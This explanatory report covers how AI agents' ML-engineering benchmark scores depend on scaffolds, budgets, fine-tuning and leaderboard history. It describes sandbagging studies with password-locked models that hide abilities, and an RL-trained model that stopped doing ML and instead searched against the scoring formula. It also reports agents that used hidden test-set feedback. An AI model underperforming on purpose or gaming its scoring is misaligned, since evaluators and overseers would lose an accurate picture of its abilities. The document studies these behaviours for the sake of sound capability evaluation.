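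Newer models still fall well short on some of these tests. On the Synthetic Sciences version of FrontierML, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523 on a normalised scale, and none of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

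### Comparing scores across tests

GPT-4o has scored 8.7% on MLE-bench, 5.4% on MLRC-Bench and 4.1% on PaperBench. These figures measure very different things, even though they look similar. The MLE-bench figure is a medal rate, and the MLRC-Bench figure is the share of the gap between a supplied baseline and the best human solution that the agent closed. The PaperBench figure is a rubric score, which an agent can partly earn with code that never produces the right result.

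The rules for failed runs can also differ. MLE-bench counts a missing submission as a failure, whereas *Automating ML for Science* repeats the whole run if the agent leaves no trained model to evaluate. A benchmark's name alone can mislead readers, because FrontierML has two versions and Claude Opus 5.5 has a score on both.

The table lists the main affordances on eight tests. No two tests have the same combination, so a model's scores on two of them could differ because of any of these affordances or because of the tasks.

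| Benchmark | Time per run | Hardware | Starting material and outside help | Feedback while working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, original set-up | 24 hours | One A10 GPU | Description and data; no viewing of solutions online | Format check; agent's own validation score |
| RE-Bench | Several limits tested | Depends on the task | Starting solution | The scoring function itself |
| PaperBench | 12 hours in the main runs | No set limit | Paper and clarifications; web, except blocked sites | No score; hidden rubric |
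| MLRC-Bench | 5 hours (10 for rainfall) | One GPU with 16 or 48 GB | Baseline code; ideas in some runs | Development score |
| FrontierML, Induction Labs | 12 hours | Ordinary processors, plus what the agent buys | $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data | Hidden tests set the final score |
| FrontierML, Synthetic Sciences | 12 hours | H100 GPUs | Collections of papers and datasets | Only measures that the agent devises |
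| *FrontierCS 2* | 5 hours | Depends on the task; limited GPU-hours | Development workloads | Limited number of scored submissions |
| *Automating ML for Science* | 12 hours | Eight H200 GPUs | Working reproduction of a published method | Validation data, where available |

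## What does training a model for the task show about its ability?

Scaffolds, budgets and affordances change a score without changing the model. An evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples or feedback from the task. If a little fine-tuning raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples contain too little information to teach a complex skill from nothing. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) provided early evidence for this. In one experiment, fine-tuning seemed to delete a model's ability to write stories with a plot twist, but further fine-tuning easily brought it back.

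The first section defines the elicitation gap for a fixed model, so a gain from fine-tuning counts toward the gap only if training revealed an ability the model already had. If training added the ability, the evaluator has measured a different model.

### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good responses. In ML engineering, a demonstration could be the log of a run in which a stronger model won a medal. The model being trained predicts each token of the response in turn, and training adjusts its weights to make the demonstrated token more likely. After one or more passes through the demonstrations, the evaluator tests the model on tasks it did not train on.

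Reinforcement learning (RL), which developers also use to train reasoning models, needs a way to score the model's attempts but doesn't need demonstrations. The training program makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. This works only if some attempts score better than others, so RL can fail completely on a task where the model never gets anything right.

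### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability remains undiscovered. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. In their coding experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model on two sets of examples. In one set, the prompts contained a password and the answers came from a version of the same model that they had trained to code well. In the other, the prompts had no password and the answers came from a model based on the much weaker Pythia-1B, which imitated good code badly.

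The resulting model writes good code with the password and poor code without it. Greenblatt and colleagues could use the password to measure the hidden ability, then see how much of it they could recover without the password.

A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords, but training on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the rest.

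The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many they trained on. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect that a model is better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on 64 of the best from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that it rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

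*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a more robust kind made with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the more robust models.

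Another method that needs no training is to write the opening of the model's response for it. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this recovers part of the hidden ability.

The strongest result for fine-tuning comes from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team locked some copies of the model so that they underperformed on certain tasks, and another team tried to recover their full performance. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked copy, whereas prompting was unreliable. Training on demonstrations of tasks where the copies were not underperforming did not work. But training sometimes also improved unlocked copies, so a large gain from one demonstration doesn't prove that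 someone had hidden the ability.

### How far this carries over to ordinary models

Password-locked models may be easier to fine-tune than ordinary ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a locked model can follow a simple rule about when to perform well, and that the good answers it learned to imitate came from a model trained specifically for the task. An ability that a model picked up incidentally from web text might be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

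ML research is also very different from the tasks in these experiments, which mostly have short answers that a program can check. An agent may fail at a Kaggle competition because it starts a training run that can't finish in time, misreads a log and gives up too early. One demonstration is unlikely to fix all three problems, even if the model can do each part correctly in other settings.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if fine-tuning doesn't reveal it.

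### Training on the tested competition

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B, a very small open-weight model, on 12 MLE-bench competitions. The model was trained separately for each competition, and each run generally took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. The model wrote a program, the system ran it, and the reward was the score from the benchmark's own grader.

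One problem was that fast programs return their scores sooner, so the model learned from them more often and shifted towards quick but mediocre methods. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each program's update in proportion to its running time. The other problem was that a program that failed at the last step got no more credit than one that never loaded the data. In a competition to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, the model stopped using ML and instead used a search based on the scoring formula. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for steps such as loading the data and training a classifier.

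The trained model beat GPT-4o running in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB on 9 of the 12 competitions. Yang and colleagues also compared it with Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 100-hour run of GPT-4o, all in AIDE. They report that it came first on 8 of the 12, but their published scores put it first on 7.

This does not make the small model a better ML engineer than the larger ones. It had trained on scores from the hidden test, which MLE-bench agents don't normally see. Yang and colleagues then used the same grader to pick the best of the small model's 128 programs, while the larger models had to submit whichever program AIDE selected. The researchers also chose competitions where the untrained model could write at least one valid solution in 128 attempts.

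The result shows that a small model can produce surprisingly good programs for a particular competition. In a leaf classification competition, its error (log loss) was 0.884 when it ran in AIDE without training and 0.124 after RL. But because training and selection both used the test score, we can't tell how much of this improvement would carry over to another competition. Yang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

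### Training on other competitions

To measure a more general ability, an evaluator has to train the model on some tasks and test it on others. This is slow with RL, because the model needs thousands of attempts and each one may involve training a classifier on a large dataset. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, shortened the attempts by generating 848 artificial tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions. Most of these tasks have only 120 to 150 data samples, so the average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14.

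They applied the method, which they call SandMLE, to three Qwen3 models using a ReAct scaffold. They tested the models on the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, none of which they had used to generate tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original competitions. The table shows medal rates for the two larger models.

| Model | Scaffold | No extra training | SFT on Claude's attempts | SandMLE |
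|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 27.3% | 18.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 9.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 13.6% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 18.2% | 13.6% | 27.3% |

One medal is worth 4.5 points, so most individual differences could be luck. Across the six rows, the models won 22 medals in 132 attempts without extra training, 22 after SFT and 32 after SandMLE. This suggests that SandMLE taught or revealed something useful in more than one scaffold. The 30B model in AIDE won three medals with or without SandMLE, though Zhou and colleagues write that SandMLE beat the original model in every scaffold.

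Without any extra training, the 14B model won more medals in the AIDE scaffold than it did in ReAct after SandMLE training. At least some of the improvement in ReAct may therefore have come from bringing out an ability the model already had, which a better scaffold would also have done.

Fine-tuning can even hide an ability. On MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle tasks, the 30B model made valid submissions on 71.0% of tasks in the benchmark's own scaffold. This fell to 17.7% after SFT on Claude's attempts, but was 83.9% after SandMLE. In the AIDE scaffold, however, SFT slightly increased valid submissions, so the SFT model had probably become too used to the format of the demonstrations. An evaluator who used only the benchmark's scaffold would have wrongly concluded that SFT had destroyed most of the model's ability.

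### A much larger gain

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, report a far bigger improvement. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, in three stages. Before this training, it won medals in 37.9% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions. SFT on general coding and tool use raised the medal rate to 47.0%. SFT on 636 runs by larger models, covering ML engineering and other scientific tasks, raised it to 62.1%. RL then raised it to 72.7%, the same rate as Kimi K3, a much larger model, in the same scaffold. Each stage's figure averages three evaluations, with standard errors between 1.5 and 5.5 points, so the overall gain of 34.8 points is far too large to be chance.

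In the RL stage, Du and colleagues divide each 12-hour run into windows that end whenever an experiment returns a result, so the model can learn from a run before it ends. All the decisions in a window share one reward, which ranges from −1 for an error that the model caused to about 2 for a result good enough for a gold medal. A small bonus or penalty depends on whether the result improved on the previous valid one.

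On a competition to identify birds from recordings, the model after SFT and the fully trained model started with similar solutions. The SFT model improved from 0.60 to 0.88 on the competition's accuracy measure (ROC-AUC), and the fully trained model improved from 0.58 to 0.964. In this case at least, RL seems to have improved how the model built on its results more than it improved the first solution.

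Du and colleagues removed competitions that overlapped with MLE-bench from the training data and also tested the model on other kinds of task.

| Test | Original model | MLExpert |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite, Du and colleagues' scaffold | 37.9% | 72.7% |
| MLE-bench Lite, Claude Code | 42.4% | 69.7% |
| NatureBench Lite, tasks that beat a published scientific result by more than 10% | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
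| Writing a scaffold for a small model, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| Improving ML algorithms on 12 MLS-Bench-Lite tasks, average score | 0.322 | 0.425 |

The gain in Claude Code shows that the model did not simply learn to use one scaffold. The results on the other tests are less certain. MLExpert attempted each of the ten NatureBench Lite tasks once, and some of its training tasks came from the same family of journals, though not from the same data. On MLS-Bench-Lite, MLExpert did better on ten tasks and worse on one, but four tasks account for almost 90% of the total improvement.

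The training method also matters. Du and colleagues started with a model that had a medal rate of 62.1%. When they trained it with two standard RL methods instead of their own, the rate fell to 56.1% with one and 60.6% with the other. An evaluator who had tried only those methods could have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

### Did training elicit the ability or add it?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the training method doesn't settle whether training elicits an ability or creates one. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model solutions it would never have found, and reinforcement learning can just make existing behaviour more frequent. They propose that training elicits an ability if it makes responses the model could already produce within a realistic budget more likely, and creates one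 if it extends the range of responses the model can produce within that budget.

For RL that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the ideal result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*) / *β*)

where *p*₀(*y*) is the original chance of response *y*, *q*(*y*) is its chance after training, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a good solution earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and *β* is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a good solution by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model originally found one in 1,000 attempts, it will now succeed about 96% of the time. If it originally found one in a billion, it will still fail almost every time.

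Training can raise a model's score a lot just by making a rare success common. Whether an ability counts as latent depends on how many attempts the budget allows, and so does whether training elicited the ability or created it.

Greenblatt and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, it would be reasonable to ask a model to act as a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Training data can supply an ability too, and the 636 runs that MLExpert learned from may contain methods that the original model didn't know.

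Evaluators could use the amount of training data as a rough guide to whether training taught a model an ability or brought out one it already had. One demonstration is too little to teach a model to code, so the locked models' rapid recovery is convincing evidence that they already could. Needing more data doesn't show that an ability was missing, since the locked models took hundreds of examples to recover on multiple-choice questions they had been able to answer all along. The number of demonstrations can also understate the amount of data. The 636 runs came to about 302 million tokens, and the model went through them eight times.

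Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a better measure, which estimates how much useful information the model absorbed:

EDL = Σ *ℓᵢ* − *n* *L*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's prediction error on example *i*, in bits, just before it trains on that example. *L* is the finished model's average error on new examples, and *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose two models each train on 100 questions with four possible answers. Both start by guessing, which gives an error of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. If the first model's error falls to 0.2 bits after five questions, it has absorbed 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 bits. If the second model's error falls only after 80, it has absorbed 80 × 1.8 = 144 bits. The first model is more likely to have had the ability before training.

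This measure depends on the training method, and part of any early improvement may come from the model learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised learning, so it doesn't directly apply to RL on day-long research tasks.

Compute is a less reliable criterion. Eight passes through MLExpert's demonstrations total about 2.4 billion tokens. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens, this would be about 0.01% as much, and the training would count as elicitation. But the comparison leaves out the compute that went into the larger models whose runs MLExpert copied, and copying a good idea takes far less compute than discovering it.

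Transfer to new tasks shows that the model did not merely memorise solutions, a possibility that Yang and colleagues' design leaves open. But it doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or added a new one, because a newly learned skill can transfer too. Transfer is stronger evidence of elicitation when the training was brief and narrow, as when a few hundred mathematics demonstrations also unlocked coding ability.

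The most direct test is to run the original model many times and see whether it ever does what the trained model does. For MLExpert, 100 runs of 12 hours on each of the 22 competitions would take 26,400 GPU-hours. Du and colleagues ran the original model only three times in their own scaffold, which is too few to tell whether training added new skills or brought out existing ones. Training most likely did both. SFT on general coding probably brought out skills the model already had, training on the larger models' runs probably added some methods, and RL may have done some of each.

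### Who can fine-tune a frontier model?

All three of these ML engineering studies used Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. For such models, whether training draws out an existing ability or adds a new one matters less to a safety evaluator, because a determined user could run the same training. The cost of the training and whether it requires demonstrations from a stronger model matter more.

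The developer of a model with private weights mostly decides who can fine-tune it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get only black-box access: they can send prompts and read responses but can't train the model or examine its internals. They also tend to have days rather than weeks. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That could be enough time to fine-tune a model on a few demonstrations, if the developer allowed it, but probably not for a programme like MLExpert's.

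Developers have reasons to be cautious about letting evaluators fine-tune a model, since an evaluator could remove its safeguards or leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce these risks by offering fine-tuning through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and put custom fine-tuning in the highest, which they match to the code's category of "more innovative" practice. Under their reading, an evaluator could have access that meets current best practice and still be unable to fine-tune the model.

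Developers can do this training themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues cite plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 as evidence that major developers intended to fine-tune models in their evaluations. The developer's commitment quoted in the first section, from a 2025 assessment of safety frameworks, also includes fine-tuning. Developers can still meet such commitments with weak tests. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions of such evaluations, because demonstrations from a weaker model may leave much of the stronger model's ability hidden.

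## How fast do scores rise after a model is released, and why?

Between October 2024 and January 2026, the best published medal rate on MLE-bench rose by about three percentage points a month. That record can rise because someone switches to a newer model or builds a better scaffold. A single model's best score rises more slowly and less steadily, because it improves only as people learn to get more out of that model. An evaluator who tested a model at release needs the single-model trend to judge how long the result will hold.

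### The record on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that gives the date and running time of each entry, but not the hardware. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware for many of the results. The table shows the results that set a new record on the full set of 75 competitions, excluding agents that used feedback from the hidden test.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Medal rate | Hours | Hardware |
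|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | 24 | One A10 |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% | 24 | Not listed |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | 24 | One H200 |
| 28 Jul 2025 | Neo | Undisclosed | 34.2% | 36 | Not listed |
| 12 Sep 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 36.4% | 12 | A800 |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Operand | GPT-5, with help from others | 39.6% | 24 | Not listed |
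| 10 Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 24 | A800 |
| 10 Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% | 24 | Not listed |
| 7 Dec 2025 | Leeroo | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% | 24 | Not listed |
| 16 Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% | 24 | Two RTX 4090s |
| 27 Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 24 | Not listed |
| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 24 | Not listed |
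| Feb 2026 | MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 24 | Two H100s |
| Feb 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 24 | A800 |
| By Aug 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 12 | H200 |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.2% | 24 | Up to two GPUs |
| By Nov 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% | 24 | A100 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 48 | One A100 |

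Some of the 2026 dates are approximate. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues) reports that its agent ranked first in February, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives 64% as the best score that month. An undated entry, AIBuildAI with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 63.1% and may also have held the record briefly.

The record medal rate rose by 44 percentage points in the 15 months to January 2026, but by only nine points in the next seven months. The results in *ScienceFlow* suggest one reason. Its agent won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions in three runs, and in only 54 different competitions across all three. Counting the best of three attempts would raise its medal rate from 70.2% to only 72.0%, whereas counting the best of eight doubled o1-preview's medal rate in 2024. The agent won a medal almost every time in those 54 competitions and never in the other 21, so making it more reliable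 would barely raise its score.

The record on MLE-bench Lite has been flat for longer.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Medal rate (Lite) | Hours | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 24 | One A10 |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2% | 24 | Not listed |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0% | 24 | One H200 |
| 12 Sep 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 62.1% | 12 | A800 |
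| 26 Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2% | 12 | V100 |
| 16 Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 75.8% | 24 | Two RTX 4090s |
| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 24 | Not listed |

Four more scaffolds have since scored exactly 80.3%, or 53 medals in 66 attempts. In ScienceFlow's runs, the agent never won a medal in four of the 22 competitions, including the dog-breed competition described at the start. Two of the other three have known problems. In one, the sample submission lacks some columns, and in the other, the top and median human scores hardly differ. The plateau on Lite may therefore be due as much to the test as to the agents.

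### One model under successive scaffolds

The leaderboard gives exact dates for three models that different scaffolds used in turn. The table compares each model's first entry on the full set with its best later entry.

| Model | First entry | Best later entry | Gain | Months between | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% | 5.3 points | 7.2 | 0.7 |
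| DeepSeek R1 | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% | 7.1 points | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% | 16.0 points | 2.6 | 6.2 |

Run time was the same for both entries in each row, so longer runs don't explain the gains. However, the periods start at a model's first leaderboard entry rather than its release. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five months before its first score appeared on the leaderboard.

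The improvement was also less steady than the monthly figures suggest. Google's MLE-STAR scaffold scored 38.7% and 44.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025, about the same as Famou-Agent in October. The whole 16-point gain then came in December with one new scaffold.

The rate also depends on how much scaffold developers already know. By late 2025, they could use ideas that other teams had worked out with o1-preview, R1 and o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more per month than o1-preview, probably because its users knew more about scaffolds and not because it had more hidden ability. An evaluator therefore can't apply 6.2 points a month, or any of the other rates, to the next model.

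For nine days, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher top score than the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro first appeared on 7 December with 50.7%, in a scaffold that also used other models for some steps. Twenty days later, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59.6% in Famou-Agent 2.0, and it stayed ahead until PiEvolve scored 61.3% on 5 January, mainly with Gemini 3 Pro. Famou-Agent 2.0 later scored 64.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, 4.9 points more than with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MLEvolve gained 4.0 points when it switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both gains are less than a third of what the new Famou-Agent scaffold had added for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they may include scaffold improvements, because a developer can change a scaffold between entries without renaming it.

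### What the newer scaffolds do differently

In tests on MLE-bench Lite, Chen and colleagues used the same models but changed how the Pro² Agent scaffold plans its work. The full scaffold keeps a list of problems that may be limiting the score, with possible solutions and a confidence level for each. It uses this list before writing its first program, and later tests one change at a time.

The first complete solution from this scaffold won a medal 57.6% of the time. The rate was 28.8% when the scaffold only searched for relevant methods, without linking them to diagnosed problems, and 12.1% when it went straight to writing code. After five evaluated solutions, the full scaffold was at 66.7% and the version that went straight to code was at 30.3%. Most of the difference therefore came from better preparation, before the agent had any scores to learn from.

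*ScienceFlow* describes a different improvement, a scaffold that saves whole working states, including code, trained models and cached data, so that the agent can return to an earlier state after a dead end. The medal rate on Lite fell from 80.3% to 66.7% without the component that decides when to return, and to 69.7% without the component that stops unpromising jobs. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points, so both components probably help, but it is uncertain which helps more.

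### When the model changes

A new model can have a large effect on RE-Bench scores. Stanford AIMS Lab compiled success rates from run logs that METR had released. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 1% of runs, o3 in 19% and GPT-5 in 38%. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months later, and it succeeded in 97%.

The data record each run only as a pass or fail, so the jump from 62% to 97% could reflect a moderate improvement that carried many runs over the threshold. The AIMS Lab also doesn't name the scaffolds. METR doesn't use the same one for every model (in its comparison with vendors' products, it ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe), so the list probably mixes scaffolds. The two Opus models may well have shared one, but this is a guess. OpenAI's results are another reason for caution, because its later models appear to get worse, with 35%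 for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

CORE-Bench provides a cleaner series, in which Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 34, GPT-5.2 37, GPT-5.3-Codex 38 and GPT-5.4 37. The gains are small partly because GPT-5 left only six tasks unsolved. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both solved 32 in the OpenCode scaffold, so a new model that greatly raises the score on one test may barely change the score on another.

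### Dividing a gain between model and scaffold

In 2024, Chan and colleagues measured MLE-bench scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o in MLAB and 16.9% for o1-preview in AIDE, a difference of 16.1 points. GPT-4o scored 8.7% in AIDE, so the new scaffold seems to account for 7.9 points of this early progress and the better model for 8.2, if the scaffold changes first. If the model changes first, the split depends on o1-preview's score in MLAB, which they did not measure.

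Call this missing score *x*. The scaffold adds 7.9 points if it changes first, and 16.9 − *x* if the model does. One common convention, the Shapley value, averages the two orders:

scaffold's share = [(8.7 − 0.8) + (16.9 − *x*)] / (2 × 16.1)

The result depends on what one assumes about *x*.

| Assumption | o1-preview in MLAB | Scaffold's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview beats GPT-4o by the same number of points in both scaffolds | 9.0% | 49% | 51% |
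| o1-preview multiplies the odds of a medal by the same factor (about 2.1) in both | 1.7% | 72% | 28% |

The lower value of *x* seems more likely because MLAB lets a model end its run early, and o1 did badly on PaperBench in a scaffold that allowed this. Measuring *x* would take three more runs through the 75 competitions. The known scores are also slightly uncertain. The leaderboard now lists GPT-4o at 1.6% in MLAB instead of 0.8%, and using the leaderboard's figures lowers the scaffold's share under the second assumption from 72% to 67%.

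Measuring all four combinations of two models and two scaffolds doesn't always show how much of a gain is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 scored 82.1% in OpenCode and 100% in CORE-Agent. Starting from Opus 4.5 in OpenCode, changing only the model or only the scaffold added nothing, but changing both added 17.9 points. The Shapley value would credit half of the gain to each, though neither change alone produced a gain of that size. Each combination had only one run, so luck may have exaggerated the pattern.

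### Pricing gains in training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, so researchers have looked for a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

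compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to train a plain model that matches the enhanced one. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with eight times as much compute scores 50% without the scaffold, the gain is 8.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and training data generated by models. They estimated that most of these enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

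Later results support the claim that low-cost improvements can help as much as a new model. The new version of Famou-Agent raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than three times as many points as the later switch to Gemini 3 Pro added. But assigning each enhancement a single compute-equivalent gain now looks wrong. On DeltaML-Bench, the ARG scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in six-hour runs but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's, so its compute-equivalent gain would be large for GPT-5 and close to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt that asks for a plan may likewise help less if the model has learned to plan during reasoning training.

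The calculation has also become harder. It requires a series of models that differ only in training compute, and developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute they used. New models also differ in data and reinforcement learning, so the gain in score from one model to the next doesn't measure the effect of extra compute alone.

In *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024), METR tried to measure directly how much a model's scores can rise after its initial training, to inform the safety margin that evaluators should add to a result. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 had raised agents' success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts and tools added about 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

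In METR's 2026 comparison, the vendors' products had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds, which fits that small effect. The effect is larger on MLE-bench, probably because scaffolds can use a validation score to guide their search in its Kaggle competitions, and because many teams have spent two years building scaffolds for it. A safety margin of 8 points would be too small for tasks like these, where someone can easily measure progress and keep trying.

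### Other reasons why scores rise

Larger time budgets explain some of the record. PiEvolve, with the same mix of models, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, although some of its runs were incomplete and the leaderboard counts missing results as failures. Pro² Agent scored 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, a difference of four medals. Part of that difference could be chance, because there was only one run at each time limit.

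Hardware also matters, although GPT-4o showed no clear gain from extra GPUs in 2024. The MARS scaffold scored 56.0% on one A100, and its MARS+ version scored 62.7% on two H100s. *ScienceFlow* estimates that its agent would have scored 63.6% with at most one GPU per task, below MLEvolve's 65.3%. That estimate is based on records of finished runs, and an agent that knew it had only one GPU might have picked lighter methods and done better. But InternAgent and MLEvolve both set records in 12 hours, half the standard time, so larger budgets can't explain the whole trend.

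Faults in the tests can raise or lower scores. Chan and colleagues list four MLE-bench competitions, together worth up to 5.3 points, whose files leak information about the test answers. They have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark so that existing entries remain comparable. ScienceFlow's developers corrected the set-up of one faulty speech recognition competition, and their agent won a medal in it. That correction could account for up to 1.3 points of the agent's 4.9-point lead over MLEvolve. On the original CORE-Bench, the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought a Claude Code agent close to the maximum score after correcting a few grading errors by hand.

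Some agents have used the hidden test itself. Disarray, a scaffold that combines four models, reported 77.8% in February 2026, which would still be the highest score in the table above. The leaderboard marked it for known leakage. The developers of another agent, Orze, say Disarray is now in a separate table because it used test-set feedback. They report matching Disarray's 90.9% on Lite without that feedback, and note that any agent with medals in 20 of the 22 competitions would get the same score. If their result holds up, agents can score above the 80.3% plateau without using test-set feedback.

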